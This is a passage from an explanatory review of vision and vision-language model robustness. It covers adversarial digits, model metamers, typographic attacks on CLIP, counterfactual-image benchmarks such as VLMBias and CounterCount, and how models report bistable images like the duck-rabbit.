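No tolerance guarantees that the model will classify both pictures correctly, and at 30 pixels it can misclassify both. A distance measure that always matched human judgment would solve the problem, but Tramèr and colleagues prove that finding one is as hard as classifying every picture correctly.

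One study tested models that other researchers had defended by training them to resist small changes. A program altered digits towards the nearest example of a different digit, and 40 people labelled the results. When the program could alter only a limited number of pixels, people agreed on a new label for 55 of 100 digits. For those digits, an undefended network gave the new label 80% of the time, while five defended models gave it only 27% to 58% of the time. When the program could instead change every pixel by up to 0.4, on a scale from 0 to 1, the undefended network matched people's labels 51% of the time and the defended models 8% to 27%.

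Another model was mathematically guaranteed to keep its correct label for 87% of the standard test digits, even if every pixel changed by up to 0.4. On 100 digits altered within that limit, it gave the original label 96% of the time but agreed with people only 63% of the time. On 50 digits that one of the researchers had altered by hand, it agreed with people 12% of the time. The proof is sound, but it guarantees only that the model's label won't change, and for many of these digits the label should have changed.

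Such a model can do well on an ordinary test because the standard collection contains only tidy, centred digits, for which crude clues work. The number of bright pixels, for example, is a fairly good sign of an 8, and it remains so after changes of 0.4 per pixel. The model's default suits this collection, so the model can score well without detecting the details that would overturn it.

Training on rotated and shifted digits brought the defended models' answers closer to people's, but the models trained against large changes still did worse than an undefended network. The experiments used only digits because networks could not yet resist large changes to other pictures. The same conflict exists for photographs, at least in principle. Tramèr and colleagues show that replacing a goldfinch in a photograph with a pineapple can change the picture by the same total amount as noise that people cannot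 see.

### Images that are equivalent only to a network

In colour vision, metamers are physically different lights that look identical. Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, made metamers for neural networks. They recorded a network's activations for a natural image at one stage of processing, then adjusted random noise until it produced nearly the same activations at that stage. The network's later stages process the adjusted noise and the natural image in nearly the same way, so the network gives them the same label.

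A network can treat images as equivalent when people do not, so people may be unable to name what a metamer shows. Feather and colleagues asked people to choose which of 16 categories each metamer belonged to. People could recognise metamers from early stages, but their accuracy fell for later ones and came close to chance (about 6%) at the last stages of standard networks. Many of these images looked like noise. Networks trained without labels gave similar results, and so did two networks trained to recognise speech, whose metamers were sounds. Training on repainted photographs, which makes networks rely more on shape, did not make the metamers easier to recognise.

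Meaningless pictures that classifiers label with confidence share a label with a real object, but a metamer also shares almost all of the network's internal representation from some stage onwards. Once two inputs have the same representation, no later stage can separate them, so a better final layer would not help. However, nobody will meet metamers by chance, and they don't show how a network handles a natural picture that supports two interpretations.

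Many of the equivalences also seem to be specific to one network. Feather and colleagues found that how well people recognised a network's metamers closely followed how well other networks did. If all networks discarded the same information, they would recognise each other's metamers even when people could not.

Adversarial training made metamers easier for people to recognise, though never as easy as natural images. Random changes of the same size during training did not help. The digit experiments, which seem to contradict these results, measured something different. Tramèr and colleagues looked at a model's final answers to pictures within a fixed distance of the original, and they note that their argument does not apply to the model's earlier layers. Among 25 adversarially trained networks, those more resistant to small changes did not have reliably more recognisable metamers.

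### Written words and the objects they label

Simply writing the wrong word on an object can also mislead a model. *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* (Goh, Olah and colleagues, 2021) examines CLIP, which learned to match images from the internet with their captions. Text in a picture is often a good clue to its caption, and CLIP learned to read. Some of its units respond both to a thing and to its written name. One responds to Spider-Man in costume, to drawings of him, and to the written word "spider". Another, which OpenAI calls the finance neuron, responds to piggy banks and to the string "$$$".

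Because both kinds of evidence drive the same unit, writing can stand in for an object. In one of Goh and colleagues' examples, a classifier built on CLIP ranked "Chihuahua" first for a photograph of a chihuahua, with a probability of 17.5%. When the word "pizza" was printed over the photograph eight times, the probability of "pizza" was 83.7% and the probability of "Chihuahua" fell to 1.5%. In a test on 1,000 photographs, the word "trash" changed the top label to "waste container" 95.4% of the time. Other words succeeded less often, including "shark" (62.2%) and "meow" for the label "Siamese cat" (46.5%).

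People have a milder form of the same problem. In the Stroop effect, they name the colour of a word more slowly and make more errors when the word spells a different colour. CLIP cannot take longer over a hard case, and Goh and colleagues found that it had a very high error rate on the same task. Later work traced the effect to particular components near the end of CLIP's vision encoder. According to *Not What You Asked For* (2026), a paper on household robots, these components copy information about text into the summary of the image that CLIP compares with captions.

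Rohin Shah objected in the Alignment Newsletter to describing this as a failure to recognise the object. When CLIP gives the label "iPod" to an apple with a paper note on it, it has had to complete a caption with a single ImageNet label, so it may have detected both the apple and the note but could output only one. Shah later added that better-worded captions greatly reduce these errors, which he took as evidence that CLIP does detect both.

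### Measurements on recent models

Tests of vision-language models support Shah's interpretation. In *SCAM*, Westerhoff, Purelku and colleagues (2026) photographed hundreds of kinds of object, each beside a sticky note with an unrelated handwritten word, and made a copy of each photograph with the writing covered. They asked each vision-language model to choose between the object and the written word. CLIP and similar encoders cannot answer questions, so the researchers tested which of the two names these encoders matched more closely to the image.

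| Model | Correct, note blank | Correct, word on note |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP encoder used in LLaVA | 99.2% | 33.9% |
| LLaVA 1.6, 13 billion parameters | 98.9% | 58.0% |
| LLaVA 1.6, 34 billion parameters | 99.0% | 84.9% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 99.2% | 88.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 99.3% | 91.1% |
| GPT-4o | 99.5% | 96.8% |

Across 99 CLIP-type encoders, accuracy fell by an average of 26 percentage points. Both LLaVA models use the encoder in the first row, yet the larger one was right far more often than the encoder alone. The encoder's output must therefore have contained enough information to identify the object in most of the photographs. The written word obscured that information when the output was compared directly with captions, but a larger language model could still use it.

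These photographs suggest that a single misleading word had become a small problem for the best models by the time of GPT-4o (2024) and Claude Sonnet 4 (2025). Newer models performed very differently on a harder test. In *Sorry Robot, Happy Human*, İncidelen, Kashkash and colleagues (2026) made 300 images that each contain two texts in the same place, one in thin, sharp outlines and the other in soft shading. At full size, people read both texts completely in 96.0% of the images.

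Six models, including GPT-5.6 Terra, Gemini 3.6 Flash and Claude Sonnet 5, usually read the outlined text correctly. None read the shaded text correctly in more than 1% of the images, even when the prompt said there were two texts and described how to find the second. When İncidelen and colleagues shrank the images until the outlines disappeared, the same models read the shaded text at least 93.7% of the time. The models could therefore read the shaded text, but almost never did while the outlined text was visible.

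Asking the models for an alternative reading mostly produced invented text. With the detailed prompt, the two Gemini models returned nearly two texts per image on average, despite instructions not to guess. The second text was usually unrelated to the shading, though it occasionally had a few correct letters, with plausible ones filling the gaps. The two Claude models nearly always returned one text. İncidelen and colleagues used only one style of lettering and did not test the shading alone at full size, so their results don't establish exactly why the models read the outlines rather than the shading. The results also concern text over text, which is a different problem from a word beside an object.

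Choosing different training data appears to be one way to reduce the influence of misleading words. Westerhoff and colleagues compared encoders that shared a design but were trained on ten different datasets, and the encoders' accuracy with the handwritten notes ranged from 68% to 92%. Changing the encoder in a finished design is less promising. In a preliminary test, giving LLaVA an encoder that was less easily misled did not clearly make it more resistant, and it lowered overall performance.

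Other proposals try to deal with the text itself. *QuISE* (2026) proposes editing out content irrelevant to the user's question, and *Towards Robustness against Typographic Attack with Training-free Concept Localization* (2026) proposes a method that requires no retraining.

Such defences face the same difficulty as a tolerance for altered pixels, because writing is often the best evidence in a picture. In an experiment by Stanislav Fort, described in the Alignment Newsletter, adding the correct word to every picture in a test raised CLIP's accuracy from 87.37% to 100%. A model that disregarded all writing would be immune to false labels but would give the same answer for a jar of sugar and a jar of salt.

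## Do vision-language models report what is in the picture or what is usually there?

Asked how many legs a dog has in an ordinary picture, a model will answer four whether it counts the legs or recalls how many dogs usually have. To distinguish counting from recall, researchers use *counterfactual images*, which show a familiar subject with one feature changed against expectation. If the pictured dog has five legs, a model that counts them will answer five, while one that relies on recall will still answer four. Four is the *canonical answer*, which is true of the ordinary subject but false of the counterfactual image.

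Most of the evidence comes from two tests built on such images. The five-legged dogs come from VLMBias, which Vo and colleagues presented in 2026 at ICLR, a machine-learning conference. Its main results cover five models from 2025. CounterCount is newer and covers 16 models, including a few from the summer of 2026.

### How VLMBias works

Many earlier tests put a misleading suggestion in the question, such as "Does the car have square wheels?" If a model answers incorrectly, the wording may have caused the error. Vo and colleagues therefore used neutral questions and put the unusual detail only in the picture.

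One AI model listed 100 well-known animal species, and another drew each from the side and then added a leg. The final selection has 23 three-legged birds and 68 five-legged mammals. Image generators produced the altered logos, and code drew the flags, chess positions, game boards, optical illusions and patterned grids. The full set has 464 pictures, each at three sizes.

To check that they knew the ordinary subjects, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 3.7, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini first answered 132 questions about 66 unaltered images, and they made no errors. For the counterfactual animals, the models then received two counting questions ("How many legs does this animal have?" and "Count the legs of this animal") and a yes/no question ("Is this an animal with 4 legs?"). Questions about other subjects used similarly plain wording, such as "stylized curves" in a question about a Nike shoe.

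The main scores come from the counting questions, plus yes/no questions for the illusions. Besides accuracy, Vo and colleagues report a *bias rate*:

bias rate = canonical answers ÷ all answers to counterfactual images

| Subject | What was unusual | Correct | Canonical |
|---|---|---|---|
| Animals | one extra leg | 2.12% | 94.14% |
| Logos | an extra stripe, ring or similar element | 6.13% | 92.99% |
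| Flags | one star or stripe added or removed | 9.25% | 88.92% |
| Chess pieces | one piece missing or replaced | 26.25% | 67.92% |
| Game boards | one row or column added or removed | 2.26% | 93.45% |
| Optical illusions | half altered, half not | 50.87% | 49.05% |
| Patterned grids | one cell that breaks the pattern | 22.44% | 43.45% |
| Mean | | 17.05% | 75.70% |

The means, taken over the five models and seven subjects, slightly understate the effect because half of the illusions were unaltered, and the standard answer to those is correct. The 49.05% in the illusion row is in effect the error rate for both halves together. Counting only the altered illusions would lower the mean accuracy to about 13% and raise the mean bias rate to about 80%.

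The models' answers were consistent and their stated confidence was high. When Vo and colleagues ran the test five times on o4-mini and Claude Sonnet 3.7, each model gave its most common answer to a question about 93% of the time on average. When asked afterwards how confident they were, the two models gave an average of 91%. Repeating the question or asking the model whether it was sure would therefore usually not have revealed the extra leg.

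### Defaults from textbooks and from the picture itself

In the Ebbinghaus illusion, two red circles of equal size look unequal because large circles surround one and small circles surround the other. Vo and colleagues altered the image so that the red circles really do differ in size, and did the same for five other classic illusions. They then asked vision-language models questions such as whether the two circles were equal.

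The five models averaged 78.02% on the original illusions and 23.74% on the altered ones, where random guessing would score 50%. GPT-4.1 had the widest gap, scoring 92.17% on the originals and 5.05% on the altered versions. The models mostly erred by giving the textbook answer that the circles are equal when they were not. People who fall for the original illusion make the opposite mistake and see a difference that isn't there.

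Claude Sonnet 3.7 was an exception, scoring 42.68% on the originals and 65.91% on the altered versions. In the preliminary check it had named every illusion and given the standard answer for each, but it evidently did not always use those answers later.

Vo and colleagues invented the patterned grids, so the grids can't have a textbook answer. Each grid is a square with 6 to 12 cells per side, and each cell contains dots or tally marks. Cells on the edge have one mark, those in the next ring have two, and the number keeps rising towards the centre. One cell breaks the pattern, for example by having two dots instead of three.

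When asked about that cell, the models gave the right number 22.44% of the time and the number that fits the pattern 43.45% of the time. So a default interpretation can come from the rest of the picture as well as from training. The remaining 34% of answers matched neither number, so the models also seem to have had trouble finding the cell or counting what was in it.

### A larger test with smaller numbers

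*CounterCount* (Alzahrani, Bin Hemid and colleagues, 2026) argues that VLMBias makes it hard to distinguish a default interpretation from an ordinary failure to see or count. Some VLMBias pictures require counting many things, such as the stars on a flag. Its edits are narrow (every animal has exactly one extra leg), and much of the set consists of geometric shapes.

Their own test has 554 pairs of pictures covering 379 subjects, from parrots and cars to company logos. An image generator made an ordinary picture of each subject and a second version with a different number of one part, such as a car with six wheels, a Mount Fuji with four peaks, or a Starbucks logo with two crowns. The researchers checked each pair by hand and replaced any that failed. They kept most counts small because models count small numbers more reliably.

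For each picture, the models answered a question such as "How many legs does this parrot have?" by choosing from four options, which included the correct number and the usual one. Across the 16 models, accuracy averaged 91.6% on the ordinary pictures and 49.5% on the counterfactual ones. People scored 98.9% and 97.5%.

The models gave the canonical answer to 39.1% of the counterfactual pictures and another wrong answer to 11.4%, so 77% of their errors were canonical. If they had chosen at random among the three wrong options, that share would have been about a third. Results were similar when the models completed a sentence with a number instead of choosing from options, with 46.8% of answers correct and 39.3% canonical.

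These averages mostly describe small and medium-sized open models. Fourteen of the 16 are Qwen and Gemma models with at most 32 billion parameters, and the other two are GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5. Alzahrani and colleagues turned off step-by-step reasoning for the main results. Without it, Claude Sonnet 5 had the highest score on ordinary pictures (96.9%) but scored only 47.5% on counterfactual ones. Two open models did better on the counterfactual pictures, Gemma-4-31B (64.6%) and Qwen3.8-27B (62.1%).

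There is also weak evidence that the models often don't count in ordinary pictures. On counterfactual pictures, accuracy fell from 69% when the correct number was two to 20% when it was seven or more, as expected if the models were counting imperfectly. Accuracy showed no such decline on ordinary pictures. A spider's eight legs should be harder to count than a bird's two, but a model that has learned how many legs each animal usually has should be able to answer equally well for both without counting.

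### Missing parts are easier to overlook

In CounterCount, models were much more likely to give the canonical answer when an edit removed parts, as with a gecko with one leg, than when it added them, as with a cat with three tails. They gave the canonical answer 64% to 67% of the time after removals, depending on how many parts were gone, and 22% to 36% of the time after additions.

Alzahrani and colleagues suggest that a missing part is easier to overlook than an extra one. Some of these errors may also come from a reasonable inference. In real photographs, one leg often hides behind another, so a picture with three visible legs is fairly weak evidence of a three-legged animal. Five visible legs are much harder to reconcile with a four-legged animal. This explanation is limited, however, because the researchers required the edited region to be fully visible and people answered these questions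 correctly.

The patterned grids in VLMBias show a smaller difference in the same direction. Accuracy was 17.26% when the odd cell had lost a mark and 27.62% when it had gained one or contained a substitute shape. But models can miss additions too, and were only 2.12% accurate on animals with an extra leg. Many of CounterCount's additions are more dramatic, such as a giraffe with five heads, which may be part of why the models tested on it did better.

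### Larger models are not reliably better

In CounterCount, larger models generally gave more correct answers and fewer canonical answers to counterfactual pictures than smaller models from the same family. Gemma 3 was the exception, with accuracy falling and the bias rate rising as the models got larger.

Vo and colleagues found a pattern closer to Gemma 3's in two older model families, Qwen2.5-VL and Pixtral. In Qwen2.5-VL, the bias rate rose from 52.56% in the 7-billion-parameter model to 67.94% in the 72-billion-parameter model, while accuracy fell from 16.62% to 13.87%. The larger Pixtral model also had a higher bias rate than the smaller one (72.31% against 58.96%), but its accuracy was slightly higher too.

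One proposed explanation is that larger models are more biased because they know more. Given the later results, that can't be the whole explanation. A larger model may have firmer expectations about dogs and also be better at counting legs, and these two changes have opposite effects on its answers. Which effect is stronger could depend on how the developer trained the model.

### What triggers the default

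If a model gives the canonical answer because it recognises the subject, making the subject harder to recognise should help. To try this, Vo and colleagues cut the relevant object out of its surroundings in the photographic images. In the drawn ones, they removed the background or changed it so much that the picture no longer looked like the original.

| VLMBias, mean of five models | Correct | Canonical | Other wrong answers |
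|---|---|---|---|
| With background | 17.05% | 75.70% | 7.25% |
| Background removed | 38.14% | 35.12% | 26.74% |

Accuracy more than doubled, so the surroundings contributed to the errors. But canonical answers fell by about 41 percentage points while correct answers rose by only 21, and the remaining roughly 20 points went to other wrong answers. With fewer cues to the usual number, the models often had to count, and often miscounted.

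CounterCount used a gentler method, keeping the parts to be counted sharp and heavily blurring everything else, including the rest of the subject. Averaged over the 16 models, accuracy rose by 4.3 points and the bias rate fell by 4.8. The effect is in the same direction but much smaller, perhaps because a sharp leg or feather is often enough to identify a bird. The two studies also used different models and pictures, so their effect sizes are not directly comparable.

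The subject's name, which CounterCount's questions normally include, could also trigger the default. The word "parrot" might lead a model to answer from learned facts about parrots without using the picture. To test this, Alzahrani and colleagues replaced the names with general words such as "animal" or "object". Neither accuracy nor the bias rate changed noticeably, so the picture alone was apparently enough to trigger the default.

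Vo and colleagues ran the reverse experiment, adding the name of the picture's subject to questions that normally leave it out. This lowered the average accuracy of o4-mini and Claude Sonnet 3.7 from 18.42% to 13.67%. Printing the name above the picture lowered the average of all five models from 17.05% to 12.56%.

Breaking these findings down by subject makes them easier to reconcile. Most of the drop in accuracy from naming the subject in the question came from chess pieces, where o4-mini fell from 44.10% to 15.62%. Accuracy on animals did not change, but it was already close to zero and could hardly have fallen. Naming the subject may have little effect when the picture shows an obvious parrot, but more when it shows a chessboard whose pieces a model might otherwise count.

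The naming experiment by Alzahrani and colleagues shows that the model doesn't need the word "parrot" in the question to answer that the bird has two legs. They conclude that the source of this knowledge can't be language alone and must lie on the vision side. But the model could have learned the number from text and recalled it on recognising the bird. Changing a word in the question tests only what triggers the default, not where the model learned it.

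### Could these simply be counting failures?

Vision-language models have trouble counting even when the picture shows nothing familiar. A sceptic could therefore argue that both tests measure poor counting rather than a tendency to report what is usually there.

Some results support the sceptical view that models miss these changes because they are hard to see or count. The models in VLMBias got only 9.25% of the altered flags right, while those in CounterCount got 78%. Different models and questions could explain some of that gap, but so could the size of the counts, since telling 51 stars from 50 is much harder than noticing a second red circle on the Japanese flag. Small details are also difficult. In VLMBias, accuracy was 17.57% for logos on shoes but 0.44% for logos on cars, where the badge takes up little of the picture. Tripling the width of the images only raised average accuracy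 across all subjects from 15.43% to 18.28%.

Alzahrani and colleagues reply that poor counting would produce a spread of wrong numbers, whereas most of the errors they found were canonical. This is good evidence that the models have a default, but it doesn't show that they can count. A system that counts badly gets only weak evidence from the picture, so a strong prior would still determine its answer, and most of its errors would be canonical too. Poor counting can therefore be one reason a model gives the default answer.

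A better test is to ask a model to count similar numbers of things with and without a familiar subject. Vo and colleagues did this with LLaVA-OneVision, a small open model, as part of an experiment on its internal workings. The model distinguished four rectangles from five 65.52% of the time, but did no better than chance with four-legged and five-legged animals (49.71%). It answered "four" for 99.43% of the five-legged animals. The model was poor at counting in general, but the familiar subject made it worse.

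A machine can also count the legs in the VLMBias pictures. Moondream-2B is tiny by current standards, but its developers trained it to mark the position of each thing it counts. It counted the legs correctly on 74.36% of the altered animals, compared with 2.12% for the five much larger models.

Tests that don't involve counting provide further evidence. *Seeing What Is Actually There* (2026) presents counterfactual images for several kinds of task. The table shows how two models answered them.

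| Task | GPT-5: correct | GPT-5: expected answer | Claude Sonnet 4: correct | Claude Sonnet 4: expected answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counting | 15.1% | 84.5% | 19.5% | 73.7% |
| Whether something is present | 57.7% | 36.5% | 62.3% | 36.2% |
| Fashion | 44.3% | 54.5% | 42.6% | 56.0% |
| Industry | 85.1% | 14.5% | 67.3% | 32.3% |
| Medicine | 31.5% | 66.3% | 41.5% | 56.8% |

The models answered according to expectation most often when counting, but both also did so on more than half of the fashion and medical questions. The tasks can only be compared roughly, because a wrong answer is more likely to match the expected one when a question has few possible answers.

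The sceptic is right about part of the gap. Poor counting explains some of the errors, particularly with large numbers and small details, and probably makes models more likely to give the usual answer. It does not explain why models do worse at the same kind of counting when the subject is familiar, or why they make similar errors in tasks that involve no counting.

### Or trick questions?

Another objection is that the models reasonably interpreted the question differently than the researchers intended. "How many legs does this animal have?" could be about the species, since people sometimes point at one animal to ask about its kind.

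Across all subjects, the five models scored 16.45% when asked how many there were and 17.65% when told to count. The instruction "Count the legs of this animal" leaves little doubt about what to do, so it should have helped much more if this misunderstanding were common. Explicit instructions to rely on the picture also brought only small gains in both studies.

The yes/no question in VLMBias is easier to criticise because vision-language models tend to say "yes" whatever the question, which is why CounterCount has no yes/no questions. Every model correctly said "yes" when asked whether an ordinary four-legged animal had four legs. On the counterfactual pictures, where "no" was always right, the models' average accuracy over all subjects was 25.11%. Vo and colleagues take this as confirmation that the models can't tell the altered subjects from the originals, but a tendency to say "yes" would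 produce the same pattern without any knowledge of animals.

The same problem affects another experiment, in which Vo and colleagues showed models the ordinary and altered animals side by side and asked whether both had the same number of legs. The models correctly answered "no" only 11.76% of the time. They may have missed the extra leg or been biased towards answering "yes". The counting questions are stronger evidence because a bias towards "yes" can't affect them.

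### How well do people do?

If people also got these pictures wrong, there would be little reason to blame the models. Vo and colleagues tested 78 people, but only on pictures of animals. Each person saw ten pictures, half of them altered, each for a fixed time between 0.2 and 2 seconds, and had unlimited time to answer.

| Viewing time | Correct on altered animals | Canonical answers |
|---|---|---|
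| 0.2 seconds | 50.00% | 34.44% |
| 0.5 seconds | 70.00% | 17.50% |
| 1 second | 82.86% | 14.29% |
| 2 seconds | 93.75% | 5.00% |

The paper's discussion gives human accuracy as roughly 45% to 96%, which doesn't quite match these detailed results. It also describes this range as performance on the whole benchmark, although nobody tested people on its flags, chess positions or grids, some of which could be difficult to judge in two seconds.

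The results suggest that people have a similar default when they can only glance at a picture. At 0.2 seconds, about two thirds of their errors were canonical. With more time, they mostly overcame it. The five models had no comparable time limit and averaged 2.12% on the same animals.

CounterCount's human scores of 98.9% and 97.5% cover the whole collection, but they come from a more favourable procedure. Twenty-five people answered each question, with up to 25 seconds per screen, and the majority answer counted. A majority can be much more accurate than its members. If each person independently had a 75% chance of being right, the majority of 25 would be right more than 99% of the time.

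The participants had also passed a qualifying test in which six of the ten pictures were counterfactual, so they knew to expect unusual images. The models had no such practice. A warning that some images were altered barely changed people's accuracy (97.8%) and raised the models' average only to 53.8%.

Unsuspecting people might therefore do better or worse than these figures suggest, but both figures are good evidence that the pictures are clear enough to answer correctly, which is what the argument depends on. Most people answered correctly after viewing the animals in VLMBias for two seconds.

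### Have newer models solved the problem?

Scores on VLMBias have risen a long way since the original study, though much more for some developers than for others.

| Model | Correct on VLMBias |
|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 13.9% |
| GPT-5 | 30.7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 28.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 42.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 16.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 21.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 16.0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 50.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 73.5% |
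| Seed2.0 Pro | 77.4% |
| Seed2.0 Lite (April 2026 version) | 80.6% |

Vo and colleagues tested GPT-4.1, GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The figures for GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and Seed2.0 Pro come from the *Seed2.0 Model Card* (2026), and the remaining three from a later table on ByteDance's *Seed2.0* page. ByteDance, which develops the Seed models, doesn't explain there how it calculated the scores, so small differences between rows may not mean much, but the rise from 16.0% to 73.5% in Google's models is too large to dismiss.

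A model's overall score can also hide almost complete failure on one subject. In Vo and colleagues' test, GPT-5 scored 84.72% on chess pieces but 4.76% on animals. *Beyond Perception Errors* (2026) reports that, on the animals alone, GPT-5.2 was right 4.6% of the time and gave the canonical answer 94.1% of the time, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 always gave the canonical answer.

CounterCount tested somewhat newer models. On its counterfactual pictures, GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5 both scored below the best open model, which scored 64.6%. Both answered without step-by-step reasoning, so their scores may understate what they can do. None of these figures covers a flagship model released in autumn 2026.

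Informal tests also suggest uneven progress. Understanding AI's *Anthropic has caught up to OpenAI in image understanding*, published in June 2026, found that Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5 could consistently solve many picture problems that the best models had failed a year earlier, but still reasoned about geometry at about the level of young children. The article tested vision in general, not counterfactual images.

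The newsletter AGI Friday published a reader's experiment with just one picture, a hand with six digits. OpenAI's Sol got the number wrong three times in a row, correcting itself each time it was told to count systematically. Claude Opus 5 answered six straight away and added that this was one more than a standard hand has.

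## What do models say when a picture can be read in two ways?

A *bistable image* can be seen in two incompatible ways. The best-known example is the duck-rabbit, a drawing of a head with two long projections that could be a duck's bill or a rabbit's ears. People usually see one animal at a time and switch between the two if they keep looking.

A model that reports four legs on the five-legged dog may have a strong default, or it may count badly. Bistable images avoid this problem. Both "duck" and "rabbit" are correct for the duck-rabbit, so a consistent answer of "duck" reflects the model's default rather than a mistake that poor vision could explain.

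An ideal test image would fit a duck exactly as well as it fits a rabbit. Under Bayes' rule, the odds after seeing it would equal the prior odds, so a model that follows the rule and gives "duck" 80% and "rabbit" 20% must have expected ducks four times as often as rabbits. Few real bistable images are that well balanced, and a drawing that looks slightly more like a duck could produce the same preference. To find out where a preference comes from, researchers change the picture or the wording and check whether the answer changes.

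### Preferences that outlast the picture

In *Evaluating Vision-Language Models on Bistable Images*, Panagopoulou, Melkin and Callison-Burch (2024) collected 29 bistable images and tested twelve models from six families. They gave each model an image and its two possible labels, then computed the probability the model assigned to each label.

Most of the models clearly favoured one label. On average, they strongly favoured two faces over a vase in Rubin's vase, where the outline of the vase also forms two facing profiles. They moderately favoured the duck in the duck-rabbit. Two Idefics models and the larger LLaVA-1.5 model were more evenly divided between the two labels.

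Changing the brightness or adding a colour tint made little difference, except to versions of CLIP and, to a lesser extent, one other model. At full strength, the tint turned the whole image one flat colour, yet most models still showed similar preferences. Such an image contains no evidence for faces or a vase, so any preference must come from the words.

Models may favour one reading of a picture partly because they prefer common words, rather than because of how they process the image. One image shows either a grimacing face or a beggar. When Panagopoulou and colleagues replaced "beggar" with the rarer word "panhandler", the models' average preference moved sharply towards the face.

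Better evidence that the language model affects the default comes from the BLIP-2 family. Some BLIP-2 models were trained on the same images and captions but use different language models, and they had almost opposite preferences for some kinds of image.

The models' preferences had little in common with people's. The direct comparison is weak, because it relies on three students who reported which interpretation they saw first. An older experiment, in which 70 people looked at eight versions of Rubin's vase, provides a more informative comparison. People favoured the faces when the two profiles didn't match, and the vase when the faces formed a continuous background. The models also favoured the faces when the profiles didn't match, but they favoured them just as much in two versions with matching profiles and never favoured the vase, so where they agreed with people, they were probably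 just giving their usual answer.

### Memorised illusions and fake ones

Famous bistable images appear widely online, often beside text that explains them. A model that describes the duck-rabbit as "a duck or a rabbit" may have detected both animals, or it may have recognised the picture and repeated what people write about it. Memorisation can therefore make a model seem better at detecting alternative readings than it is.

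In 2024, Tomer Ullman tested whether models rely on the picture by showing them fake illusions, which resemble a well-known illusion but lack its effect. For example, a fake duck-rabbit could be a drawing in the same style that shows only a duck. A model that relies on the picture should describe an ordinary duck. Takatsuki, Doi and colleagues write in *(How) Do MLLMs Report Bistable Images Like Humans?* (2026) that Ullman's work and later studies found that models can report the illusion anyway.

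The altered illusions of Vo and colleagues also test for memorisation. Sun, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Do VLMs Perceive or Recall?*, likewise found that models often keep their original answer after a change that is obvious to people. The models may be remembering the original, but Sun and colleagues list other explanations, including low image resolution and training that never required a model to answer consistently about an image and its altered copy.

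Fake and altered illusions can show when a model is relying on recall, but not how it handles a picture that really is ambiguous. To study this, Takatsuki and colleagues generated new duck-rabbits. They gave an image generator two prompts for the same picture, "drawing of a duck head" for the upright view and "drawing of a rabbit head" for the view after a 90-degree turn. Another AI model then named the animal five times in each position. The researchers kept a picture only if at least four of the five answers were duck-like in one position and at least four were rabbit-like in the other. Fifty of the 100 candidates passed.

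No model could have learned captions for these pictures, because the pictures were made after the models were trained. A model might still have learned about duck-rabbits as a type of drawing. That seems unlikely to have mattered, since none of the tested models identified even the famous version as an illusion when asked for a general description.

### Duck or rabbit, but rarely both

Takatsuki and colleagues tested five LLaVA models, which share a vision encoder design, and ran fewer tests on four models of other kinds. All nine are small open models from 2023 and 2024. The usual instruction was "List every animal in the image, each in one word". The researchers started each answer with "I see a" and examined the probabilities of what came next.

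The LLaVA models preferred the duck when the famous duck-rabbit drawing was upright, but a slight rotation made the rabbit more probable. The models' preferences also reversed at some angle for 37 to 44 of the 50 new drawings, depending on the model. The researchers used that angle for many later tests because the two animals are about equally probable there.

A red circle drawn near the duck's beak also made "duck" more likely, and one near the rabbit's mouth made "rabbit" more likely. For the LLaVA models, the places where the circle helped each animal roughly matched where people look when they see that animal. The match was less clear for two of the other four models, so it may depend partly on the vision encoder.

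Verbal hints such as "It starts with 'r'" and "It's Easter" also raised the probability of the rabbit. The Easter hint has also been found to influence people. Hints worked far less well when the picture did not show the hinted animal. In LLaVA-1.5 7B, first-letter hints raised the probability of the hinted animal to 23–43% on ambiguous drawings, but only to 3–5% on pictures of the other animal alone. When the picture showed only a rabbit, the hint "It starts with 'd'" mostly produced other animals beginning with d, such as deer and donkeys.

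The models could give either answer, but they rarely gave both. Takatsuki and colleagues found each model's eight most probable continuations of the answer and added up the probabilities of those that named more than one animal. For LLaVA-1.5 7B, the total was about 10% near the angle where the two animals were equally probable, and lower at other angles. For the other LLaVA models, it was 3% or less.

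A model might name only one animal because "I see a" leads into a single noun. To test this, the researchers made a matching picture for each drawing, with a duck and a rabbit side by side in the same style. Given the same instruction and opening words, the models gave at least 98% of the probability to answers that named more than one animal, so they can name two animals when they treat the picture as containing two.

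When asked how many objects were in the picture, the LLaVA models almost always answered one for the duck-rabbits and two for the side-by-side pictures. The models gave different answers for another bistable image, whose outline can be seen as a raven or a bear.

| Model | Probability of answering "1" object | Share of probability on answers naming several animals |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 7B | 18% | 51% |
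| LLaVA-1.5 13B | 35% | 43% |
| LLaVA-1.6 Vicuna 7B | 60% | 45% |
| Llama3-LLaVA-NeXT 8B | 84% | 0% |
| LLaVA-1.6 Mistral 7B | 94% | 0% |

Models that counted one object named one animal. This makes sense because the raven and the bear can occupy different parts of the picture, while the duck and the rabbit are two ways of seeing the same head.

The prompt can also make models less likely to name only one animal. Adding "There are two animals" raised the share of answers naming several animals to between 37% and 56% in the two LLaVA-1.5 models, though three of the non-LLaVA models barely changed. The added statement isn't strictly true of a duck-rabbit, so a model that names both animals may be following the prompt as much as recognizing both in the picture.

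### Following the two animals through a model

Takatsuki and colleagues then examined how LLaVA-1.5 7B arrives at one animal. They measured how much each layer added to the final scores for "bird" and "rabbit" (the model's usual first words for the two). Both scores rose sharply from around layer 20 and stayed in competition until the end, so the model did not rule out either animal early.

Much of that rise came from attention, which lets one token take in information from others. Some attention components drew on parts of the drawing that suggest a duck, and others on parts that suggest a rabbit. The researchers also used the logit lens, which converts the activations of individual image tokens directly into word scores, and found that some patches of the drawing gave "bird" and others "rabbit". Setting the activations of one animal's patches to zero reduced that animal's probability almost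 to zero, so the model was using those patches.

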